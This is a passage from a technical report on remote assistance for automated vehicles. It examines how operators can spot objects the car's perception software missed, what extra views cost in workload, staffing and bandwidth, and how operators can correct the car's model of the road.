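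The remedy is to stamp every frame and object list with its capture time and draw only matching pairs. If the video is slower, the software can hold the boxes back until the right frame arrives, without adding to the video's delay. If the object list is slower, the software has to hold back the video instead, which leaves the operator 150 milliseconds less than the 3.2 seconds otherwise available to stop for the ladder. The software could also move the boxes to where the objects should be in the current frame. For stationary objects this requires only the car's own motion, but for a pedestrian it also requires guessing whether she will keep walking.

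### Lidar points on the video

Lidar points drawn on the video show the operator that something is there even if the detector doesn't recognise it. The operator matches the points to the picture by position, as with boxes. A ladder the detector missed can appear as a row of points slightly above the road with no box around it.

The row may have very few points. The test vehicle in *Revisiting Direct Control* (Kuczma, Tadeja and Nowicki, 2026) carries a scanner with 128 layers, each of which takes 512 readings per turn, or one every 0.7 degrees. At fifteen metres, neighbouring readings are 18 centimetres apart, so a four-metre ladder across the lane gets about 22 readings from each layer that hits it. At sixty metres, it gets five or six. Each turn takes a tenth of a second, during which a car travelling at 30 km/h moves 83 centimetres, so the software also has to correct for the car's movement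 within a single scan.

That scanner is also mounted higher than the cameras, at 1.4 metres above the ground rather than 0.6, so it can detect objects behind a low wall that blocks the cameras' view. If the software projected every scanned point onto the video, points from behind the wall would appear on the front of it.

Schrank and colleagues summarise an online study in which software coloured the points by object type and laid them over real driving footage. When visibility was low, the coloured points improved people's awareness of the situation. But the colours depend on a classifier, so a ladder that the software mistakes for part of the road may get the road's colour. Colouring the points by height or distance would avoid this.

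### The view from above

A bird's-eye view puts everything on one plane at a common scale. Viewers match objects by their distance and direction from the car, which they judge badly in a camera image. The view can also show objects that a forward camera can't, such as a ladder beside the rear wheels.

A missed object looks different depending on how the software builds the view. If it draws the object list, the ladder is absent. If it plots lidar points, the ladder may be a short line of dots. If it stretches the camera image over a flat ground plane, the ladder is a smear, because one row of pixels at sixty metres covers about 1.2 metres of road. Schrank and colleagues list poor object recognition, missing height information and errors in the transformation among the drawbacks of the view from above.

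Boker and Lanir (2023), in *Bird's Eye View Effect on Situational Awareness in Remote Driving*, compared an ordinary forward view with two layouts that added a bird's-eye view. The bird's-eye view did not improve situational awareness and sometimes made important features harder to perceive. Kuczma and colleagues describe it as a crowdsourced study of 150 people who watched without driving.

Kuczma and colleagues set out to challenge that result with a real car-sized vehicle. Eighteen people, mostly students, drove it remotely around a car park course with a parking space, a tight turn, a chicane and a stop line. Each drove one lap with three cameras, one with lidar points seen from above and behind, and one with a "fused bird's-eye view". The fused view showed forward video next to a top-down picture of the lidar points, so this experiment also tested adjacent windows.

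| View | Lap time | Collisions | Distance from stop line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras | 149 s | 1.53 | 45 cm |
| Video and lidar side by side | 144 s | 1.65 | 27 cm |
| Lidar alone | 168 s | 1.88 | 28 cm |

Participants gave the combined view the best usability score, but the evidence that it improved driving is much weaker. Lap times differed significantly only between the combined view and lidar alone. Collisions did not differ significantly between any two views, and the average was slightly lower with cameras alone than with the combined view. The collision figures don't support the claim by Kuczma and colleagues that the combined view "maximizes safety margins".

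The results also don't really contradict Boker and Lanir, who measured what people perceived. Kuczma and colleagues measured how people drove, and did not test whether they noticed omissions. The lidar pictures might not have helped drivers notice them anyway. To avoid overloading the drivers, the software filtered out the ground with a height threshold of 0.2 metres, which could also have removed a ladder a few centimetres high. In the combined view, the ladder could still have appeared in the video, but a driver using lidar alone would have had no picture of it.

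### Views the operator opens

A view on demand can remove the clutter without removing the information. In the simplest version, the operator presses a key to hide or show the boxes on the video. The picture stays in place, so the operator can keep looking at one spot and match boxes to objects without effort. Hiding the boxes also removes the lines that covered the ladder. But the operator still has to be looking near the ladder to notice that it has no box when the others reappear.

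If the raw feed is hidden until the operator opens it, a ladder that the car fails to detect won't prompt the car to request help or the operator to open the feed. The operator would have to open it out of habit.

Some evidence suggests that extra feeds do harm when they are always on the screen. Mutzenich (2022) found that people in a remote-operation task had worse situation awareness when a rear-view feed was present. This supports hiding the rear feed while the car drives forward, but it doesn't show that hiding the front feed would be safe.

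Nielsen and colleagues point out that an adjustable view also gives the operator the extra work of choosing a view. They recommend smooth transitions so that the operator doesn't have to work out the scene again after each change. If the display moved smoothly from the camera image up to the view from above, the operator could keep track of the ladder throughout, instead of having to find it again after an abrupt switch.

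### Showing the raw picture first

Software can also control the order in which the operator sees the video and the boxes. When a session opens, it could show the bare video for two seconds, let the operator tap anything in the planned path, and only then add the boxes, so that they can't distract the operator from the first look. If no box covers a tap, the system may have missed an object, and the software can flag the possible omission without the operator having to compare the views.

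This suits a remote assistant whose car is standing still. For someone watching a car approach the ladder at 50 km/h, two seconds would take well over half the available time. The operator also has to recognise the ladder unaided, so showing the raw picture first preserves people's existing ability to do so but does not improve it.

Radiology offers a way to test the idea. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of three radiologists using 180 chest X-rays, 120 of which showed a single nodule or mass. They set the CAD boxes to a sensitivity of 80%, so about 24 of the abnormal images would have had no box on the abnormality. A similar study of road scenes, with the boxes sometimes present from the start and sometimes delayed, would show whether the order affects how often viewers notice objects that have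 no box.

### Highlighting points that belong to nothing

Lidar allows a more direct cue. The software starts with all the lidar points and removes those on the road surface, those inside the box of a listed object, and those that match buildings or kerbs on a stored map. The display then highlights any cluster of the remaining points in or near the planned path. A ladder in the path that was missing from the object list would be highlighted because no box would account for its points.

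Whether the ladder remains visible depends largely on how the software removes the road. Suppose the top of the ladder is 8 centimetres above the asphalt and the lidar's height readings have a standard error of 2 centimetres. If the software treats everything below 6 centimetres as road, it keeps about 84% of the ladder's points and wrongly keeps about one road point in 740. Requiring three or four neighbouring points above the threshold would remove nearly all the false ones. A 20-centimetre threshold would remove practically all of the ladder. Real roads have slopes and bumps, so a 6-centimetre threshold would produce more false clusters than in this example.

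The highlight would also miss objects for reasons unrelated to the road. Glass and wet black surfaces may return too few points. A pedestrian standing against a van may fall inside the van's box, so the software counts her points as part of the van. The method also can't reveal misclassifications, because a school bus labelled as an ordinary bus still has a box that accounts for all its points.

False alarms do much less harm when a car shows unexplained points to an operator than when it brakes for them. A planner that uses a map of free space may already brake for such points, but a car that did so for every pile of leaves or cloud of spray would be unusable. An operator can dismiss a highlighted pile of leaves at a glance, though nobody seems to have tested how many false alarms operators would tolerate.

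### Showing what the software is unsure about

If the detector gave the ladder a score of 0.35 and the threshold for the object list is 0.5, the display could still draw a dashed outline around it. The operator would then check only a few candidates instead of the whole picture. For an uncertain label, the display could name both leading classes, such as "bus or school bus", so the operator knows to look for the stop sign.

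This covers only errors that come with a low confidence score. If the detector never proposed the ladder as a candidate, there is no score to display, and the road there looks as certain as any other empty stretch. The detector can also assign a wrong label with high confidence. Lowering the threshold for dashed outlines catches more weak candidates but also marks more shadows and patches of tar, and operators who keep finding nothing inside the outlines may stop checking them.

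### A second model that compares image and map

A vision-language model, which takes pictures as well as text, can look for mismatches itself. *NAVPATCH* (Sun, Tao and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for a small wheeled robot, which plans its path on a costmap, a grid that records where it may and may not drive. The system corrects this grid with three operations. ADD inserts an obstacle the sensors barely registered, such as a cable on the floor. REMOVE clears something the robot may drive through, such as a curtain. EXTEND enlarges the area to avoid around something like a traffic cone.

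Every five seconds, the model processes the whole camera image and lists the kinds of object that need a correction. A separate detector then searches for those objects in the following frames, and a third network outlines each one. The software collects the lidar and depth-camera points inside the outline, and rejects observations with too few points or an outline too close to the edge of the image. It changes the map only when enough good observations accumulate within 1.5 seconds.

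The robot reached its goal without a collision in 43 of 50 trials over five indoor layouts. Sun and colleagues also compared the system's corrections with labels they had made by hand. The system failed to make the right correction for 42 objects, about a quarter of those that came into view, and 13 of these failures were missed additions. The layouts contained eight objects that needed adding, and each layout had ten trials, so the system missed about one addition in six. It missed only one of the thirty additions in the layout devoted to low obstacles, so the other twelve misses must have come from about fifty additions in the remaining layouts, most of which mixed different kinds of correction.

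The vision-language model often named the right object, but the detector then failed to find it. The system also made many wrong corrections. No labelled object there needed the correction in 40.7% of the cases where it committed one. When the researchers let it act on every frame, that share rose to 68.4%, while the share of missed objects fell only from 24.9% to 22.4%.

NavPatch corrects the planner's map and has no operator, so these trials measured the robot's driving and the system's own omissions. Its corrections could be displayed to an operator as cues, where a false one is less harmful. The operator could approve each REMOVE correction before the robot drives through what the model has classified as a curtain. NavPatch would need to be much faster for road use. The robot's top speed was 0.8 metres a second, so it moved at most four metres between the vision-language model's checks.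 A car at 50 km/h covers 69 metres in that time and could reach the ladder before the model had processed an image of it.

Like any second network that reads the same cameras, the model may also repeat the first one's mistakes.

The signal-detection model from the previous section gives an idea of how a cue's own omissions affect the operator. In its example of 100,000 scenes, the software missed 100 hazards and an ideal observer caught six or seven of them. If a cue appears for 60 of those hazards and in 2% of all other scenes, about 3% of the scenes with a cue contain a missed hazard. That is thirty times the overall rate, so the observer becomes much readier to report one and catches about 26 of the 60. Missed hazards are rarer than before in the scenes without a cue, so the observer catches about one of the remaining 40, compared with the two or three expected if no scene had a cue.

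## What the second view costs in workload and attention

While an operator searches the video for a ladder, they can't review the car's proposed path or respond to the next car's request. A good layout or cue can shorten the search, but the search still takes attention, and a fleet needs more staff to cover the extra time. Video also uses far more mobile data than an object list.

### Measuring the load

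The usual questionnaire for measuring workload is NASA's Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). After finishing a task, people rate its mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, and their own performance, effort and frustration. Researchers combine the six ratings into one score, often from 0 to 100. *AV-TLX for measuring (mental) workload while driving AVs* (2025) cites a study by Stapel and colleagues in which inexperienced drivers on a complex road averaged 42.6 when they drove manually and 42.9 when the car drove itself.

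The score covers the whole task, so researchers can isolate the workload a view adds only by comparing sessions with and without it. If the scores barely differ, the view may be easy to use, or people may have ignored it.

Eye tracking helps tell these apart because it records how long and how often people look at each window. One can change without the other. In *Situational Awareness, Drivers Trust in Automated Driving Systems and Secondary Task Performance* (2019), giving drivers information about the situation affected their monitoring ratio but not their monitoring frequency.

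Researchers can also add a secondary task, such as pressing a button whenever a light comes on. If people respond to the light more slowly when the display has a second view, that view probably takes up some of their spare attention. Response times and errors on the main task are the most direct evidence. A feed that adds four seconds to each decision but halves missed objects may be worth having even if everyone rates the work as harder.

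### Why operators may stop looking at the feed

The psychologist Christopher Wickens, who also worked on the helmet-display experiment with tanks and mines, developed a model of visual attention with colleagues in the early 2000s to predict where pilots look. They called it SEEV, after its four terms:

attention to a window = salience − effort + expectancy + value

Each term has its own weight. Salience is how strongly the window catches the eye, and effort is the work of moving the eyes or head to it. Expectancy is how often the window shows something new, and value is how much that information matters to the task. Some versions multiply expectancy by value, so in those versions a window where nothing ever happens gets no deliberate looks, even if an event there would be serious.

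A raw feed that rarely differs from the rendering does badly on most of these terms. The ladder is a thin grey line that doesn't flash or change colour, so its salience is low. A feed on a second monitor takes effort to check. Missing the ladder could have very serious consequences, so value is high, but the feed seldom shows the operator anything the rendering doesn't.

Even very valuable information can get little attention if it rarely appears. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the drawing gives the operator useful information ten times a minute, worth one unit each time, and the feed reveals a missing object once in 100 hours, worth 1,000 units. Over 100 hours, the drawing provides 60,000 units and the feed 1,000. An operator who divided attention in proportion would watch the feed 1.6% of the time, or about one second a minute.

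A one-second glance every minute would have about a 7% chance of overlapping the 3.2 seconds available to order a stop at 50 km/h. Two half-second glances a minute would take the same total time but raise the chance to 12%, so both the number and the length of glances matter. Neither figure allows for the time needed to recognise the ladder.

Expectancy also comes from experience, so an operator who has overlooked every discrepancy so far will believe there are none. An overlay reduces the effort of checking, and highlighting a cluster of lidar points makes an object more salient, but disagreements remain just as rare.

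In some jobs, operators may neglect the rendered view. In *Guiding, not Driving*, Tener and Lanir (2025) had 14 people with teleoperation experience try a tablet prototype for giving cars commands such as "Bypass from Left". Three of them said the video was so dominant that an operator might miss things at the edge of the screen, such as a warning sign. An operator who watches only the video may see a ladder without realising that the car hasn't detected it. But another participant, who had built a similar fused view from several sensors, reported that its users stopped looking at the cameras.

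### Long watches

People also get worse at noticing rare events the longer they watch for them. Norman Mackworth studied this for the Royal Air Force during the Second World War and published the results in 1948. His participants spent two hours watching a pointer step around a blank dial once a second, and pressed a key whenever it jumped twice the usual distance. This happened 12 times in each half-hour. Participants missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and between 26% and 28% in each later half-hour. People who alternated half-hour watches with half-hour rests did not show this decline.

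The miss rates alone don't show whether people saw the jumps less clearly or became less willing to report them. In the signal-detection model, the miss rate would rise from 16% to 26% if d′ fell by 0.35 or if the criterion rose by 0.35. More rest might help in either case, but a sharper picture would mainly help if people saw the jumps less clearly.

Mackworth's figures don't apply directly to a street scene. His dial was much duller to watch than traffic, but its double jumps were far more frequent than missed ladders are likely to be.

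Vigilance matters most in jobs that require continuous watching. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (2026) treats sustained monitoring as mandatory in remote driving. Remote drivers also have to keep steering, whereas safety drivers may have nothing to do for hours. Remote assistants who answer short requests don't have to keep watch for two hours at a time, but they can still get tired.

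The companies' letters to Senator Markey describe different working hours. Interiano wrote that Aurora's specialists work 12-hour day or night shifts and must leave their workstations during breaks. Tesla's operators typically do 7.5 hours of active work, with two 15-minute breaks and a half-hour lunch. May Mobility gives its agents ten minutes' rest for every 75 minutes worked. That schedule may suit agents who answer requests, but if they had to watch feeds continuously, each stretch would be two and a half times as long as the half-hour in which Mackworth's participants did best.

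### The cost of the control method

Most workload research on vehicle teleoperation compares ways of giving commands. In *Evaluation of Teleoperation Concepts to solve Automated Vehicle Disengagements*, Brecht, Gehrke and colleagues (2024) asked eight experts to rate six methods in five simulated traffic situations. Averaged over the situations, direct driving ranked worst for mental demand and "perception modification" ranked best. In perception modification, the operator corrects the car's model of its surroundings, as in Feiler and Diermeyer's concept for phantom objects.

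Experts ranked perception modification well on workload even though the operator has to see raw sensor data as well as the car's model, so an interface with both views need not be exhausting. But the ranking is probably due more to how little the operator has to do. The experts judged from videos how demanding each method would be, without operating anything, and none of the five situations involved an object missing from the car's model. Half of them thought perception modification couldn't handle a left turn through oncoming traffic.

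Brecht and colleagues also cite an experiment in which real operators had less mental load with perception modification than with direct driving. Its measures included a workload questionnaire, heartbeat intervals and skin conductance. The control methods differed, so the experiment doesn't measure the extra view's effect on workload either.

Tener and Lanir measured usability and acceptance but not workload. On a scale where 1 is best and 7 is worst, their prototype scored 2.78 overall, close to a benchmark of 2.82 from other products. It scored 3.46 for information quality, somewhat worse than the benchmark of 3.02. Six participants asked for a full surround view, particularly to the rear, and five wanted cameras they could control. Operators' requests for more views are therefore a poor guide to whether they have attention to spare.

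The two papers disagree about how long the operator stays with the car. The experts assumed that the operator could disconnect immediately after a simple correction, but Tener and Lanir point out that someone may have to watch until the car has carried out a command. In that case, the operator could search the feed while waiting without lengthening the session, but the car would already be moving, which would leave less time to stop it.

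Colley, Westhauser and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing ROADS*, measured workload directly. They had 23 people with no experience of remote control guide simulated cars through roadworks, with between one and four cars asking for help at once. Participants chose from suggested paths, placed waypoints or drew a trajectory with the mouse, and completed the NASA-TLX on 20-point scales after each trial:

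| Condition | Average workload |
|---|---|
| Choosing a suggested path | 6.06 |
| Placing waypoints | 7.95 |
| Drawing a trajectory | 9.74 |
| One request | 5.50 |
| Two requests | 7.77 |
| Three requests | 8.85 |
| Four requests | 9.54 |

The screen layout was the same for all three methods, so the 3.7-point difference between drawing trajectories and choosing suggested paths comes from the control method. At the default zoom, guiding one car through the roadworks took at least three inputs with suggested paths, seven with waypoints and ten with drawn trajectories.

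The increase of four points from one request to four is harder to use as evidence about a second view, because each extra request could put another picture on the screen but also added a car that someone had to guide within the same two minutes. The eye-tracking results have the same problem. When several cars needed help, participants spent more than a quarter of their looking time on a side panel that could show a second car. If a raw feed took up a quarter of a 30-second session, that would be 7.5 seconds. But participants had good reason to watch the side panel, because the car there would soon need their help, and SEEV predicts that they would look less at a feed that almost always agreed with the drawing.

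### Changing only the display

To measure how a view affects workload and attention, researchers need to keep the task and the control method the same and change only what is on the screen. *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* comes fairly close. Its 36 participants used a full display and one that showed fewer elements while the car was driving itself. Both displays kept the video, so the study varied only the information around it. The researchers asked about usability and user experience but not workload. Everyone also used the full display first, so they had already practised the scenario when they tried the reduced version.

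Research on people riding in automated cars provides better measurements of mental load, though it tests something other than a second view. Colley, Eder and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of Semantic Segmentation Visualization on Trust, Situation Awareness, and Cognitive Load*, used augmented reality to colour the objects the car had recognised. They tested 32 people in a simulation and 41 with real driving video. The colours improved situation awareness while cognitive load stayed low.

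Other additions seem more demanding. *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (2026) summarises an earlier comparison in which showing the car's own planned path increased trust, but showing the predicted paths of other road users increased cognitive load. *Effects of Scene Detection, Scene Prediction, and Maneuver Planning*, by Colley, Rädler and Glimmann, also found that the 216 participants in an online study liked predictions less than other kinds of information.

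Workload depends on more than the amount of information shown. *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving* (2022) tested explanations at three levels of detail. Workload was higher at the middle level than with no explanation, especially when the explanations were purely visual. At the most detailed level, it was about the same as with no explanation, although the researchers suspect that the design of their experiment may explain this.

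Small experiments can easily miss a modest increase in workload. The workload scores in the roadworks study had standard deviations of about 4 points. If people's scores with and without a feed correlate at 0.5, the differences between them also have a standard deviation of about 4 points. An experiment with 23 people would then have an 80% chance of detecting an increase of 2.3 points. Having the same chance of detecting a one-point increase would require about 125 people.

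These visualisations all added software output to a scene that people could already see. Operators who get a raw feed in addition to a drawing have to search a second picture, which may be harder than reading coloured shapes on a familiar one. No published experiment seems to have measured this extra workload for remote operators.

### From seconds to staff

Waymo had about 70 agents on duty in February 2026, or one for every 43 cars. Waymo hasn't published how many requests they handle, but McNamara reported more than 400,000 paid trips a week, which is about 2,400 an hour. If each trip produced one request that took 20 seconds, 13 agents would be busy on average. At 30 seconds, 20 would be busy. When traffic was three times the average, the extra ten seconds would raise the number of busy agents from 40 to 60.

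The effect on waiting times can be much larger. Imagine a single agent who gets 100 requests an hour at random moments, with handling times that vary randomly around an average of s seconds (an exponential distribution). The agent is busy for a share ρ = 100s ÷ 3,600 of the time, and

mean wait = s × ρ ÷ (1 − ρ)

If requests take an average of 20 seconds to handle, the agent is busy 56% of the time and the mean wait is 25 seconds. If they take 30 seconds, the agent is busy 83% of the time and the mean wait is 150 seconds. The wait grows sixfold when handling time rises by half because the agent has much less idle time in which to clear a backlog.

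A team that shares one queue does much better, even if each agent has just as much work:

| Agents sharing a queue | Requests an hour | Mean wait at 20 s handling | Mean wait at 30 s handling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 25 s | 150 s |
| 2 | 200 | 9 s | 68 s |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.3 s | 9 s |
| 70 | 7,000 | almost none | 0.2 s |

In a pool, a request waits only if every agent is busy, whereas with separate queues it can wait behind a long session while another agent is idle. Even with pooling, the extra handling time requires more staff. The company would need 14 agents to bring the ten-person team's mean wait back to 0.3 seconds.

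Waymo's agents share a pool, but they need certification for each kind of request, and only the American event response team handles the most complex ones. The pool for each kind is therefore smaller than 70 agents. Requests may also arrive in bursts, for example when a storm or power cut affects many cars at once, which would make waits longer than those in the table.

Nalevanko wrote that Zoox watches how busy its staff are across its centres. If necessary, it brings in more people, moves sessions to another centre or makes fewer robotaxis available. A slower check could therefore mean fewer cars on the road instead of longer waits.

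Ten seconds per request is only an assumption. If an agent looked at the bare video for two seconds before the boxes appeared, and the average session grew from 20 to 22 seconds as a result, the mean wait for the single agent would increase from 25 to about 35 seconds. Motional and Waymo also measure how long their agents take on a request, which gives agents a reason to skip the extra look. A company that wants its agents to search the feed could set aside time for it, so that careful agents don't get worse scores.

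If one person could watch four feeds at once, constantly watching a fleet of 3,000 active cars would require 750 people on duty, more than ten times Waymo's present number. Alternating half-hours of work and rest would double that to 1,500. Four feeds per person may be optimistic. In pilot tests, Colley and colleagues found that four simultaneous requests were highly demanding, although their participants had to guide the cars as well as watch them.

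The agents who answer requests could not easily do this watching as well. Wolf, Krauss and colleagues (2025), in *Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads*, cite an argument by Dix and co-authors that one person can't support a vehicle while overseeing a whole fleet, because of the mental effort of understanding each situation. They split the work between a fleet manager, who monitors many vehicles and makes no safety-critical decisions, and remote operators, who each deal with one vehicle at a time.

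### The cost of sending the pictures

An object list needs much less bandwidth than video. Suppose the list has 100 objects and uses 40 bytes for each one's class, position, size, direction and speed. At ten updates a second, it takes up 0.32 megabits per second. A modest video stream takes up 5 megabits per second, about sixteen times as much.

The amount of data a second view adds depends on which view the operator already has. Adding the object list to the video increases the data by about 6%, but adding the video to the object list makes the total nearly seventeen times as large.

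Sending video only during requests avoids most of this data transfer. Streaming continuously for an hour, one car would send 2.25 gigabytes of video and a fleet of 3,000 would send 6.75 terabytes. If each car instead opened its feed for one 30-second session an hour, the fleet would send about 56 gigabytes in that hour.

Simpler pictures can also save data. The scenes in *How different levels of semantic segmentation affect human perception of driving scenes* are coloured by object type, so they have far fewer colours than ordinary video and could compress much better. But if the colours came from the car's own classifier, the operator would not have an independent picture.

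When the car is stationary, sending still photographs may be a better way to save data. A 5-megabit stream at 30 frames a second averages only 21 kilobytes per frame. One 300-kilobyte photograph every five seconds would use about a tenth of the data and probably show a thin object such as a ladder more clearly. The operator would see less of anything that moved between photographs, so the car would still need to send live video before the operator approved a path through traffic.

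## What an operator can do after seeing a discrepancy

An operator who has spotted the ladder still has to tell the car about it. Some interfaces accept only the answer to a question the car has sent, while others let the operator redraw part of the car's model of the street. Which errors an operator can correct therefore depends on the channel:

| Channel | Ladder missing from the object list | School bus labelled as an ordinary bus | Phantom object in the lane |
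|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no answer | Only if the car asks about that spot | Yes, if the car asks about the bus | Yes, if the car asks about the object |
| Path or lane suggestion | Yes, by routing the car around it | Only by withholding a path | Only if the car agrees to drive through the object |
| Stop | Yes, if there is time | Yes | No, the car has usually stopped already |
| Direct control | Yes, at low speed | Yes | Yes, unless automatic braking intervenes |
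| Editing perception | Yes, if the tool can add objects | Yes, if the tool can change labels | Yes |

A yes-or-no question is quick to answer, but it limits the operator to the subject of the question. If the question is about a double-parked van, the operator can't respond to a ladder beyond it unless the screen also has a button for holding the car or reporting something else.

The operator can set waypoints by tapping points on the road. According to Brecht and colleagues, the car then validates the path and works out its own trajectory. This can take the car around the ladder. But the ladder is still missing from the object list, so if the car later changes course to avoid a cyclist, the software won't account for the ladder and the car may drive over it.

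Suggesting a path works less well against phantom objects. Feiler and Diermeyer (2021), in *The Perception Modification Concept to Free the Path of An Automated Vehicle*, point out that a planner usually searches all the free space for a drivable path, so if a path exists and the planner can't find it, the fault is probably in perception. They therefore question why a car that was stuck a moment ago should be able to follow an operator's path on its own responsibility when the same phantom still blocks the way.

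An operator can give some instructions without correcting the object list. After a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica, a remote agent contacted 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, according to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026).

The operator can order a stop without identifying the object or giving its exact position, so a stop command is the best option when someone is late to notice a ladder in the road. But a needless stop can cause a rear-end collision or block an ambulance. Stopping also doesn't correct the car's object list, so the car may drive over the ladder once the operator releases it.

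Direct control does not rely on the object list, but it suits only low-speed manoeuvres, such as steering around a ladder after the car has stopped. Bulletin's *Sicherer Betrieb fahrerloser automatisierter Fahrzeuge* (2026) reports slalom tests with the Loxo Alpha and the BFH Smartshuttle in which steering remained stable at up to 6 km/h even with a delay of 850 milliseconds. A car at that speed moves 1.4 metres during the delay, compared with nearly 12 metres at 50 km/h. The operators called high delays demanding but manageable with training.

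### Moving the planner's limits

Le Large, Brecht and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Aided Trajectory Planning for Automated Vehicles through Teleoperation and Arbitration Graphs*, let the operator change the limits within which the car plans. The planner has to keep the car between a left and a right boundary, and also has to satisfy

θ ≤ θ_stop

where θ is the car's distance along its reference path and θ_stop is the furthest point it may reach. The operator sees live video above an interactive picture of the car's model, and can move these limits.

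In one simulated scene, the perception software reports a smoking manhole cover as an obstacle. The car stops after 6 seconds and requests help 25 seconds later. At 57 seconds the operator moves θ_stop beyond the smoke, and the planner computes a trajectory through the supposed obstacle. The operator approves it at 61 seconds, watches the car drive through, and hands control back at 78 seconds. The operator can stop the car at any point during the manoeuvre.

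In the other scene, the obstacle is a concrete barrier that has fallen off a truck, and the operator changes the limits so that the car can pass it. The car's model contains an obstacle in both scenes, and the operator has to look at the video to tell smoke from concrete. An operator who confused them could approve a trajectory into the barrier.

An operator could use the same limits to keep a car away from a ladder it hasn't detected, by moving θ_stop in front of the ladder. But this system connects an operator only after the car has stood still for a set time, and a car that hasn't detected the ladder doesn't stop for it.

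*Dynamic Collaborative Path Planning for Remote Assistance of Highly-Automated Vehicles* (2023) describes a similar approach, in which the car's operational design domain (the conditions in which its automation may drive) is temporarily widened and software helps the operator construct a path. At that stage the software had handled only fairly simple scenarios, and studies with human operators were still to come.

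### Editing the car's model

Perception modification, the concept by Feiler and Diermeyer that the first section mentioned, works one stage earlier. A module between the perception software and the planner applies the operator's changes, m, so the planner works from m(f(s)). The procedure has these steps:

1. The car stops because a detection blocks every path its planner can find, and it requests help.
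2. It sends the operator its video, object list, grid map, intended behaviour and current trajectory.
3. The operator's software projects the video onto a sphere around a 3D model of the car, and draws the detected objects, occupied grid cells and lidar points in the same space.
4. The operator clicks on the ground to draw a polygon around an area that is safe to drive on.
5. The module tags every detection inside the polygon as "ignored". The display shows the car's new path, but the car stays where it is.
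6. If the path looks right, the operator switches from planning mode to driving mode, and the car follows it.

The operator is responsible only for the marked area, while the car handles everything outside it. If the area stops being drivable, the operator has to withdraw the polygon. This suggests the module would also ignore a pedestrian who walked into the polygon after the operator approved it.

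Feiler and Diermeyer recommend limiting the car's speed to give the operator time to react. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, a network delay of 0.3 seconds and braking at 6 metres per second squared, a car needs 5.6 metres to stop from 10 km/h and about 21 metres from 30 km/h. Tagging individual objects instead of an area would be safer, because a pedestrian who arrived later would have no tag. Objects in the object list can be tagged this way, but a grid map records only which patches of ground are occupied.

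With this version, an operator can only mark an area as free. The operator can't add a ladder to the rendered scene, although the survey by Majstorović and colleagues describes the concept as also able to mark ground as occupied.

Feiler and Diermeyer tested the tool in a driving simulator on five cases. In three, a phantom appeared in the object list, the grid map or both. In another, the phantom was in the grid map one metre in front of a real object, and in the last, the car had correctly detected a real obstacle. Operators freed the car when it had stopped unnecessarily and recognised when it was right to stop. The paper doesn't give the number of operators, trials or mistakes, so it shows that the tool works but not how often people would misuse it.

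The phantoms in the object list may also have been easy to expose. The researchers could create them without lidar returns, and the operator's display included the lidar points, so an empty box would have looked suspicious. By contrast, a steaming gully cover, the paper's example of something a car could ignore, may well return laser light and fill its box with points. The simulation also left out the mobile network's delay.

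Kerbl and Diermeyer (2026) have since extended the concept and presented a proof of concept in *How to Assist the Perception of Automated Vehicles Remotely*.

In a simpler form of perception modification, the operator only has to tap to label an obstacle. In *Interaction Methods for Teleoperation*, Nick, Käppler and Deml had 18 people resolve six recorded traffic situations in three ways. In one block of trials, participants labelled an obstacle "free", "static object" or "dynamic object". In the others, they drew a path or tapped waypoints.

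| Method | Average workload (1 to 21) | Average time per request |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling the obstacle | 4.98 | 28.1 s |
| Drawing a path | 6.91 | 33.6 s |
| Tapping waypoints | 6.21 | 36.3 s |

Labelling was significantly less work than either alternative, but the differences in time were not statistically significant. Nick and colleagues did not report how often people chose the right label, which matters for the "free" button because one wrong tap could send a car into a real object. The situations were recordings, so no participant saw a car act on a mistake.

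Participants evidently relied on the video. All 18 rated the relevance of the front view 7 out of 7, while information about the sensors averaged 2.39. But the touchscreen already showed the obstacle as a blue rectangle, so the study did not test whether people could find and report an object the car had missed.

### Deleting a phantom and adding a missed object

Feiler and Diermeyer explain that lowering a detector's confidence threshold makes it miss fewer real objects but report more phantom ones. They consider missed objects unacceptable in an automated vehicle, so they expect phantoms to persist and want operators to delete them. Each deletion therefore undoes part of the precaution of setting the threshold low.

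Suppose, with invented figures, that cars stop for 1,000 doubtful objects, 900 of them phantoms and 100 real obstacles. If operators keep 5% of the phantoms and delete 2% of the real obstacles, they delete 855 phantoms, cause 45 needless delays and send two cars towards real obstacles.

If engineers improved the detector so that only 100 phantoms remained, operators would make 95 correct deletions but still send two cars towards real obstacles. That is one dangerous deletion for about every 48 useful ones, compared with one for every 428 before, so the case for letting a single person delete objects gets weaker as the detector improves.

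The 2% probably wouldn't stay constant either. When phantoms cause nine in ten stops, the low-prevalence effect could make operators more likely to delete a real obstacle.

Mistakenly adding an object usually does less harm, because the car waits or steers around an empty spot. It can be dangerous if the car brakes sharply in front of another vehicle or moves into the oncoming lane to avoid a ladder that isn't there. If the operator fails to add a real ladder, the car is no worse off than it was without an operator.

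Adding an object is harder to do well, though. A phantom is already on the display, so the operator only has to enclose it. For a missed ladder, the operator has to supply the position and size that the detector failed to provide. With the camera from the ladder example, clicking five pixels too high on a flat road places the ladder too far away by these amounts:

| True distance | Error in the position |
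|---|---|
| 15 m | 0.4 m |
| 30 m | 1.6 m |
| 60 m | 6.7 m |

The software could move the click to the nearest cluster of unexplained lidar points, provided the ladder returned any.

Tracking software that discards unconfirmed detections would also need an exception for objects that a person added, so that it keeps the new entry. Someone would have to delete the entry once road workers had removed the ladder. If the company shared the entry with other cars, one operator could protect the whole fleet, but an entry that was wrong or out of date could divert all those cars around an empty patch of road.

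Adding a missed cyclist is rarely practical because the cyclist will have moved by the time the operator has drawn a box. Ordering the vehicle to stop makes more sense.

Changing a label can be safe or risky, depending on what the car does in response. If an operator relabels an ordinary bus as a school bus with active signals, the car waits, but the reverse change lets it drive on.

### The school bus in Austin

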